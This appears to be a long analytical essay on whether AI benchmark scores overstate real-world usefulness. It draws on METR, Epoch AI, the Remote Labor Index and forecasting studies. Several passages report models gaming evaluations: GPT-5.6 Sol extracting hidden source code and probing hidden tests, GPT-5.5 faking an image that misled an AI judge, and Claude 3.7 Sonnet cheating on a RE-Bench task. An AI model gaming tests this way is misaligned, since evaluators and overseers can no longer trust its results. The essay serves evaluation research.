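SWE-bench relies on automatic tests, but in a real project a maintainer also reads the proposed change, called a pull request (PR), and decides whether to merge it into the main version of the code. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compares the two standards in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). It recruited four maintainers from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 repairs by five models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All but 31 of the repairs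 had passed the tests, and METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written them.

Maintainers can be fussy or inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human repairs that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. METR divides each model's merge rate by this baseline. If maintainers would merge a model's repairs for 34% of the tasks, its adjusted merge rate is 34/68, or 50%.

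The adjusted merge rate averaged 24 points below the SWE-bench score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Roughly half of the repairs that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some were merely verbose or ignored the project's standards, but others broke other code or failed to fix the reported fault.

Slow adoption can't explain this gap, because the maintainers judged the work itself. Part of the gap clearly comes from what the tests leave out, since SWE-bench's automatic tests don't check whether code is tidy. We can't tell from the study whether targeting the benchmark widened the gap. A model trained heavily to pass tests might well write code like this, but so might a model that hadn't been told the project's standards. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems. It also points out that the models had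 one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after a review.

The true gap may be somewhat smaller. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any repair that failed the tests, and a small check supported this, finding a wrongly rejected repair for only one of 27 tasks. OpenAI's audit of the benchmark found that overly strict tests were more common than that. OpenAI explains that the tasks come from long exchanges between contributors and maintainers, which don't always produce a clearly isolated problem.

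Higher scores went with more mergeable code, but the two did not always rise together. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, many repairs went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality, so the score rose while the merge rate barely moved. The next Claude model in the study mostly improved code quality. Across all five models, the merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the score, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best available when they came out, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The study is therefore good evidence that SWE-bench overstates how useful models are, but weak evidence that it overstates how fast they are improving.

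### From faster coding to finished software

In 2025, METR reported that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers down, a result that surprised many people, including its own researchers. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) cites the trial as showing a 19% fall in productivity. The best models at the time could complete 40% to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. METR says the maintainers' verdicts make the slowdown slightly less surprising, since code that passes its tests may still need a lot of work.

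The developers in the trial were using the tools, so a failure to adopt AI can't explain the result. The effort of checking and correcting the model's work could explain it, and so could inexperience with the tools. The trial is now mainly of historical interest, because the tools have changed a lot since early 2025. Its result also conflicts with a study in *Science* of more than 30 million pieces of Python code. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that less experienced programmers used AI most, but that experienced ones got the productivity gains. That study observed people who chose when to use AI, whereas METR ran an experiment.

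Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, then compared their output over the next 30 weeks. They studied autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; interactive agents, which write and edit code alongside the developer; and autonomous agents, which work alone on an assigned task. The table shows the percentage increase in output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved bundle of related changes, and a release is a version of the software packaged for use.

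| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228 | 741 | 658 | 1,628 |
| Files changed | 51 | 187 | 52 | 290 |
| Commits | 36 | 109 | 34 | 179 |
| Pull requests | 11 | 65 | 72 | 148 |
| Projects worked on | 14 | 26 | 14 | 53 |
| Releases | 10 | 20 | – | 30 |

The study's best-known figures, 180% more coding activity and 30% more releases, match the sums for commits and releases, but they don't cover quite the same tools. The 180% includes commits from autonomous agents, while the researchers calculated no release effect for these agents because they can't release software themselves. Without those commits, coding activity rises about 145%, still nearly five times the increase in releases.

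Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks. A person still has to review the code, combine it with other people's work and decide when it is ready, and writing code faster doesn't speed up those steps. They model each stage of production as a combination of the previous stage's output, X, and human effort, H. With the values that best fit the autocomplete results, the standard form of such an equation is

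Y = (0.75X⁻³ + 0.25H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where X, H and the stage's output Y all equal 1 before AI arrives. The exponent of −3 reflects an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human effort. Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228%, so X = 3.28. If human effort stays at 1, Y is 1.54, a predicted rise of 54% in files changed, compared with the 51% in the table. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise Y only to 0.25^(−1/3), or 1.59.

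The researchers chose these values to fit the data, so the close match isn't independent confirmation. Interactive agents did better at the middle stages than the equation predicts, probably because they do more than write lines of code. If agents take over more of the later stages, the bottleneck should ease. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that Demirer attributes the bottlenecks to workflows designed before AI, and suggests smaller teams and more people working on the final stages.

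This is evidence for slow adoption in the sense that the developers had the tools but the work around them had not changed. The study doesn't directly measure software quality, so it can't distinguish a shortage of reviewers from a surplus of code that doesn't deserve release, a problem METR's maintainers would have recognised. It also doesn't compare output with benchmark scores, so it can't detect targeting.

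The study offers some evidence that better models make people more productive. Among the first developers to adopt Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the extra activity stabilized while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's leading models, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. Early autocomplete users in 2022, whose model didn't change during the study, showed no such rise. The researchers conclude that the growing effect came mainly from better models rather than practice with the tool.

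The benefits to software users are harder to see. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat. The share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them or had time for them. These figures also exclude software that companies write for their own use.

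### Two tests built from paid work

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both test whether models can do work that people pay for, but models do much better on the first. On Epoch AI's podcast, Burnham described OpenAI's GDPval as close to saturated. On the Remote Labor Index, the best model still fails more than four in five projects.

Experts grade GDPval by comparing each result with a professional's. Burnham emphasises that its tasks are self-contained. The model receives a clear assignment and the documents it needs, can search the web, and usually produces a document. It has no colleagues to consult and no project history to learn.

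Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built *Remote Labor Index* from whole projects. They started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website for hiring freelancers, and excluded those that didn't suit a standard test, such as local photography and back-end programming. They hired 358 freelancers, bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each, and added some projects from elsewhere. After several rounds of checking, they kept 240 projects in 23 categories, including architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. Each project includes the original instructions, input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, though some took more than 100 hours.

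Three people grade each AI result against the professional's version and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. Partly finished work counts as a failure. The researchers report that graders agreed 94.4% of the time, but two graders who each passed 3% of projects at random would agree about 94% of the time, because nearly everything fails. This hardly matters, though, because the failures were often blatant. One AI produced an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes, and 17.6% of the results had technical faults such as corrupt or empty files.

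When the test came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives later scores of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, puts the best score in July 2026 at 16.1%.

Part of this rise comes from a better harness. The newer models could use more than 30 professional programs and work for up to 24 hours, and a second AI agent criticised each result until the first agent had fixed the faults or used up its budget. The Center for AI Safety says this loop improved the results but doesn't say by how much. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 both ran in Claude Code, so the harness probably doesn't explain the difference between them. Fable 5 needed a larger budget, $150 per project instead of $50, because its prices were higher.

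Differences in the work probably explain most of the gap between the two benchmarks. Writing a report from supplied documents suits a language model, while designing a ring or animating an advertisement requires it to operate visual software and spot visual errors. Mazeika and colleagues found that the few early successes were mostly in audio, images, writing and gathering data from the web, and that agents often failed to check their own work.

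Particular missing skills seem to cause many of the models' failures, and unreliability over long tasks seems less important. If a model had a constant chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work, it would succeed less often on longer projects, but the Center for AI Safety found no such decline. Models could finish some work in minutes that would take a person hours, such as digital art, yet failed at some tasks that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music.

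Comparing GDPval with the Remote Labor Index can't show whether laboratories targeted GDPval. All but ten of the Remote Labor Index's projects are private, which makes direct preparation harder, but they also involve different work, so either difference could explain a gap in scores. Separating the two explanations would require a private set of GDPval-style tasks or evidence of what the laboratories trained on.

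Automatic grading could introduce a further error. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it matched human graders on earlier models. The judge then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, nearly three times the human graders' figure, and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, more than twice their figure. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that didn't match its 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D file to catch this, and AI judges are bad at using 3D software. The judge still ranked the models about right, so it could help track relative progress.

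An AI model that scores low on the Remote Labor Index could still be useful to a freelancer. A designer might use its rough design for a ring and correct the prongs, but the index would count the uncorrected design as a failure. The index also leaves out work that involves talking to clients or working in a team, so even a perfect score wouldn't mean that AI could do every remote job.

### A recurring gap, or unreasonable expectations?

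On the same Epoch AI podcast, Adamczewski and Burnham disagreed about what such evidence means. Adamczewski thinks that researchers repeatedly design a test to capture something broad, models do very well on it, and the practical effects fall short. His disappointment with GPQA is one example, and GDPval is another. GDPval's creators hoped it would be an early indicator of automation, but he doesn't see its high scores reflected in productivity statistics. He suspects that long, complicated work is inherently hard to turn into a test, in which case the next benchmark will probably disappoint people too.

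Burnham thinks people infer too much from GDPval scores, as they did with GPQA. A high score means only that a model can do self-contained tasks of the same kind, and he says it would have been foolish to expect more. He borrows a comparison from Florian Brand, who points out that fixing a single bug is also a self-contained task. Models that became good at it changed how programmers spend their time without replacing them. In their review of these benchmarks, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on such tests to go with practical usefulness, but not to show that AI can do a whole job.

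Adamczewski replies that people will always want to generalise from a test, and that nobody can say exactly which tasks are similar enough. This is a serious difficulty for Burnham's position. Someone who buys an AI system wants to know how it will do on next month's work. A score that applies only to tasks like those in the test isn't much help unless the buyer can tell whether that work is similar enough.

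In MirrorCode, Adamczewski's own benchmark, a model has to recreate an existing program without seeing its code. It gets the documentation and can run the original any number of times, so it can always check whether its version behaves correctly. Adamczewski expected the tasks to be very hard, but models recreated a program of about 16,000 lines, which he guesses would take an unaided engineer several weeks. Models can evidently do large amounts of work when the goal is completely specified and easy to check. This suggests that the simpler tests leave out the difficulty of working toward a less clearly defined goal. Freelance clients rarely give such complete instructions, and software projects have unwritten standards.

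Burnham also argues that the practical effects have been larger than the pessimists admit. Stanford HAI reports that about 53% of the population had taken up generative AI less than three years after it reached the mass market, so it spread faster than personal computers or the internet. Revenue at the leading companies has grown historically fast. Stanford HAI also estimates that by early 2026 generative AI was producing an annual consumer surplus of $172 billion in the United States, which is the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. GDP doesn't count this surplus, so productivity statistics could miss much of the benefit.

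Programming provides evidence that people use AI at work. Demirer and colleagues found that by early 2026 Claude Code had signed or written more than 5% of commits to public GitHub projects. The true share is almost certainly higher, because developers often submit its work under their own names. Burnham says coding agents have become useful even for tasks that don't obviously resemble those in benchmarks.

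There is also some evidence of broad improvement outside programming. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged how AI handled over 6,000 job tasks. The researchers found little evidence of abrupt jumps on narrow sets of tasks and much more evidence of steady improvement across many tasks. If laboratories had been improving their models only on the tests they publicise, the gains should have been patchier. But the study included only text-based tasks that a language model could plausibly do, which leaves out much of the work that models fail at on the Remote Labor Index.

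Revenue and use are good evidence that people find the models valuable, though they don't show that any particular benchmark predicted that value. Investment is weaker evidence because it partly reflects hopes for future models. On balance, Burnham seems right that higher scores have gone with more useful work, at least in programming and writing, but Adamczewski also seems right that a score alone is a poor guide to how much more useful the work is. METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the apparently successful repairs, even though the test was made from real software faults.

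Burnham concedes that a model's usefulness beyond the tested tasks may not be evidence of general ability, because AI companies may have trained it on many more tasks than outsiders can see. This matters to anyone who hopes to predict how a model will handle unfamiliar work, though it makes little difference to a customer. He suggests keeping two very different tests hidden, perhaps one of dull office work and one of video games, and watching whether scores on both rise together. Even then, he says, a company might happen to have bought a training environment that closely resembled one of the tests.

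## Do combined indices and forecasts correct for the problem?

Combined indices are also based on the idea of watching whether very different tests rise together. They pool scores from many benchmarks so that preparation for any one matters less. Forecasters have a related problem, because they must decide how much a future score will mean.

### One scale for 41 benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores on 41 benchmarks into a single number for each model. Epoch AI's *Overview* explains that this allows comparisons over periods long enough for any single test to saturate.

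Epoch AI took the method, called item response theory, from educational testing, where it compares students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the basic formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores change as capability rises. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three from the scores alone, without using release dates or computation. Models that took several tests let Epoch AI compare the tests' difficulty. If the same models do well on one test and badly on another, the second must be harder, and Epoch AI can then place a newer model that took only the harder test on the same scale. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

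ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, have the same difficulty, about 145, but slopes of 0.21 and 0.08 respectively. A model that improved from 140 to 150 on the index would rise from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

The same slopes show how targeting affects the index. Suppose preparation raises a model's score on one benchmark from 50% to 60%. The log-odds, ln(score / (1 − score)), rise by 0.41, and dividing by the slope gives the apparent gain in capability, about 2 points on ARC-AGI or 5 on WeirdML. If the model's 40 other scores show no such gain, the fit treats most of it as noise and the index hardly moves. If preparation raises all 41 scores in the same way, they are all consistent with the higher estimate, and the index rises by the full amount. Epoch AI accepts models with as few as four benchmark scores, and for those models,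 preparation for a single test matters much more.

Preparation that helps every model equally cancels out. If all models gain on AIME, the fit rates AIME as easier, and if they all gain equally on everything, fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 removes the shift. But some inflation remains if preparation grows over time, as in the earlier invented example. If GPT-5's developers prepared more broadly than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, some of the 20 points between the two models are inflation, and this distorts the scores of every later model because Epoch AI uses that gap to set the scale.

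Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that developers can optimise for certain benchmarks, which leads the index to overestimate some models. Epoch AI runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards, which reduces selective reporting of scores but doesn't prevent developers from optimising for the benchmarks. An essay from August 2026, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, makes the more basic objection that the index measures a propensity to score highly across benchmarks, which is related to ability but not identical to it.

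### How closely do scores move together?

A combined index makes little sense if its benchmarks measure unrelated skills. Epoch AI checked this with rank correlations, which are 1 when two benchmarks rank models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median correlation across pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank on one benchmark therefore predicts its rank on another almost as well when the two are in different categories as when they are in the same one.

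These correlations are less impressive than they look. Some pairs of benchmarks may have as few as five models in common, and with five models, two unrelated tests would show a correlation of 0.7 or more by chance about 12% of the time. The wide range of release dates matters more. METR's time-horizon results run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two the same way. Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates pushes correlations up for this reason. For a customer choosing between two models from the same month, a benchmark like Fiction.liveBench, which covers only models released since December 2024, is a fairer check.

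Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what remains once the common factor is removed. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmarks that explains the most variation between models. The first component explains about half of that variation. All its main weights are positive and fairly similar: 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, 0.28 for a mock AIME and 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified. Contest mathematics therefore follows the general trend about as closely as anything else in the data.

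The analysis needed a complete table of scores, but real tables have many gaps. Epoch AI filled each gap using the five most similar entries, which probably makes the benchmarks look a little more alike than they are.

The second component was only borderline significant. It gives positive weights to tests of operating software and doing office tasks, and negative weights to tests of video and vision and to the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five models highest on this component were all from Anthropic, and the five lowest, including GPT-5, were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models were good at that but unexceptional at advanced mathematics. The remaining components were no larger than random data would produce.

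The essay offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it gets better scores everywhere. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The essay treats the pattern in Claude's scores as slight evidence for the contingent world. It treats laboratories' heavy spending on specialised training environments as better evidence, though such training might also generalise well.

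In a contingent world, as the essay puts it, someone has to pay for every percentage point on every benchmark, and a model's scores are little guide to its performance on tasks that nobody paid to improve. The index would still be a fair summary of the tested skills, but a poor forecast of performance on something new. The same correlations fit both broad ability and broad targeting, so they aren't evidence against targeting.

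Unusual tests could show which of the two worlds we are in. If models still ranked in the order the index predicts on a test their developers had not prepared for, that would favour the deep world. But outsiders don't know what the models have practised. EBR-bench, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced in July, tests whether models learn from their mistakes by having them play a complicated board game, *Earthborne Rangers*, repeatedly. Epoch AI has found little evidence that they do, and a high index score did not reveal that this important ability was missing. But the *Claudiness* essay cautions that tests the best models fail tend to attract attention, so a few striking failures can make the models look more uneven than they are.

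### Do rankings survive when scores don't?

Even if every score is too high, the order of the models could still be right. The best evidence for this comes from image recognition. For most of the 2010s, researchers competed to classify the test images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, as accurately as possible. They kept tuning their models against the same images, which is a milder form of what laboratories are now accused of doing.

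In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new ImageNet test set of 10,000 images. They took photographs from the same website as the original creators and from a similar period, and had crowd workers check the labels in the same way. Models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set than on the original. The models also did worse on a second measure, which counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the model's top five guesses. That drop was equal to about five years of progress.

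The order of the models hardly changed, however. On the new images, accuracy followed the line

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2.

A model that scored 70% on the old test would score about 57.5% on the new one, and a model that scored 80% would score about 68.6%. A 10-point lead on the old test became an 11-point lead on the new one. Newer models lost slightly less than older ones, whereas they should have lost the most if researchers had been fitting their models to the old images.

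Recht and colleagues concluded that scores fell mainly because the new images were harder, which is h in the earlier formula, (1 − k)I + h, and not because of the inflation, I. They supported this by building two more test sets from the same pool of photographs, choosing images that more crowd workers had judged to match their labels. The average fall shrank from 11.8 points to 3.2 on one set, and accuracy rose by 2.1 points on the other. All the images had correct labels, so a detail of how the researchers picked them changed the average score by about 14 points.

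Recht and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can't rule out inflation that is the same for every model, but such inflation wouldn't change the ranking or the rate of progress. The rankings were reliable for gaps of several points but not for tenths of a point. On the old images, the leading model, PNASNet, scored 82.9% and a closely related model scored 82.5%. On the new ones both scored 72.2%, and the related model moved from fourth place to first.

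Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, concludes from this and similar studies that benchmarks are good at ranking models but bad at measuring them. His boldest example is ImageNot, a data set of noisy web images that researchers designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible. When they trained the important models of the ImageNet years on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because they worked even though they broke the statisticians' rule that a test set should stay locked away.

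Those models shared a training set, though, and researchers retrained all of them on the same ImageNot data. Developers of language models choose their own training data. Hardt argues that this threatens the rankings too, because a worse model may have had more training for the test. His remedy is to give every model the same training for the test before comparing them, as he and Dominguez-Olmedo did, but outsiders can't do this with most of the leading models.

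The more unequally models were prepared for a test, the larger a lead must be to show a real difference in ability. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the fresh copy of the school arithmetic test than on the original, while others scored almost the same. A lead of that size on the original could have come entirely from preparation, but a lead of 30 points could not. The ten leading models on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 were within about 6 points of one another, so the ImageNet result offers little reassurance about their ranking.

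Combining benchmarks doesn't restore the old stability. Hardt compares a benchmark made of many tasks to an election, with tasks as voters and models as candidates, and research on voting shows that no way of combining rankings is perfect. The more diverse the tasks, the more sensitive the result is to irrelevant changes, and adding weak models to a popular multi-task benchmark can reorder the strong ones. ECI combines scores differently, but Epoch AI says new data can slightly shift a model's ECI value even when the model's own scores haven't changed.

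### METR's time horizon

METR measures a task's difficulty by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays experienced professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, then has each model try every task six times. It fits a curve that predicts a model's success from the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time. The formula has the same shape as Epoch AI's, but uses the logarithm of human time in place of an estimated difficulty.

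A model with a two-hour horizon is expected to solve about half of the tasks that take people two hours, however long the model itself takes. Its chance of success varies from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR partly protects its measure against targeting by running the tests itself, keeping some tasks private, and using open models only through providers that promise not to retain data. But the tasks are self-contained, precisely specified and automatically graded, like the training environments that laboratories buy, so a developer could prepare for them without seeing them. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic grader.

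The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult than two-minute ones. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. A burst of progress on METR's chart could partly reflect models moving through the range from two to 30 minutes.

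The measure had a serious problem in June, when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer, and in others it used trial submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. The model's result depends almost entirely on how METR treats the attempts in which it cheated.

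| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings. METR's March 2025 report put the doubling time at about seven months since 2019 and three and a half months since 2024, so the choice of scoring rule can shift the estimate by the equivalent of 16 to 32 months of progress. None of the three rules is clearly right. Counting every exploit as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, while counting every exploit as a failure ignores the chance that it could have done the task without cheating. METR considers none of the figures robust.

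METR had few long tasks with which to test Sol. In January, METR (2026) had raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and had changed or removed some tasks that were easy to exploit. But according to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR calls any horizon beyond 16 hours unreliable. METR still judged that Sol was not far ahead of other models. Its independent measure had failed, so it based this judgment on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, even though the measure was meant to check scores of that kind.

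In November METR published a new version, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, says that progress on some abilities is still exponential but that models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This pattern would be expected if training on automatically graded tasks had raised scores on those tasks more than general ability, but also if judgement were simply harder to learn.

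Infobae reports in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) that METR also examined Anthropic's internal data and found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The figure comes from a benchmark index that Anthropic uses. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement. If preparation for such tasks also grew faster after October 2025, some of the measured acceleration comes from growing score inflation.

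### Forecasting an olympiad gold

A forecaster who expects laboratories to target a test should predict a high score sooner and treat that score as weaker evidence of progress. In 2022 most forecasters expected high scores to come later than they did. Between June and October that year, the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 people for a tournament on long-term risks. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes some as specialists and others as "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate prediction.

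Forecasters predicted when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad and how it would perform on three benchmarks. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| IMO gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
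| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Forecasters may have underestimated AI, or they may have been forecasting general ability and failed to allow for how hard laboratories would work on famous tests. All four outcomes are test results, so they fit either explanation. The four errors also aren't independent, since anyone who failed to foresee the rapid improvement of language models would have been wrong on every one.

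The forecasters were too optimistic about green hydrogen and the capture of carbon dioxide from air, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. On the 38 questions with known outcomes, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. For benchmark scores, that rule has an advantage over human judgement because, if laboratories have been targeting a test and continue to do so, the trend already includes the effect. However, the rule doesn't show what the score is worth. The tournament's question about whether artificial general intelligence will exist by 2030 will be somewhat more informative, because no single exam decides it. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and specialists 9%.

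### Adding the missing time

*AI 2027*, a widely discussed scenario published in 2025, rests partly on a forecast that explicitly tries to correct for the limits of tests. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) predict when a laboratory will have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the laboratory's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. Their "benchmarks and gaps" method begins with RE-Bench, a set of realistic, automatically scored AI research tasks. They fit an S-shaped curve to past scores, which puts saturation in 2026, and then estimate how much longer it will take to get from saturation to a superhuman coder.

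They divide that time into seven gaps. The table gives their individual median estimates and those of professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch, in months of progress at the 2024 rate.

| What the test leaves out | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complicated bodies of code | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work without supplied tests or clear feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
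| Several projects that depend on one another | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to the company's work | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Greater speed and lower cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The medians add up to about 43, 33 and 75 months. The forecasters then shorten these totals to allow for AI speeding up AI research, and also adjust for delays. In April 2025 the method gave median dates of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. Lifland moved his median to 2030 a month later after criticism of the model.

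This is better than assuming that AI has an ability once it saturates the test for it. Forecasters have to list what the test leaves out, and readers can disagree with one row without rejecting the rest. But the estimates are mostly judgement. Lifland and Jurkovic say they have better data for the gaps in task length and in speed and cost than for the others. The third row, on work without automatic feedback, is the most relevant to the worry about targeting, and its estimates differ by a factor of six. Lifland's 80% interval for the first row runs from 2 to 144 months.

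The method also corrects for what RE-Bench omits but not for inflation in the RE-Bench score. If a laboratory trained on many similar research tasks, its models would saturate the test early, and the remaining distance would be longer than the table implies. Only the last row allows for that. Lifland and Jurkovic did remove one source of inflation by dropping a task on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated.

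Their simpler method, which extends METR's trend, also includes a correction. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need to handle real projects that take the best people about six months. He set the equivalent horizon on METR's suite at ten years to allow for how METR chooses its tasks and times its human testers. That twentyfold increase is about 4.3 doublings, which adds about 19 months to the forecast at his estimate of 4.5 months per doubling.

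Records of real work could eventually replace such guesses. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data released by OpenAI and Google to argue that extrapolations of METR's chart and the original *AI 2027* forecast both greatly overestimate the length of research tasks that AI can handle. He writes that the tasks OpenAI's models could complete inside the company at an 80% success rate lengthened far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either had implied. But four months at one company is a short record, and employees may give a model messier tasks as they come to trust it, which would hold down the measured length even as the model improved.
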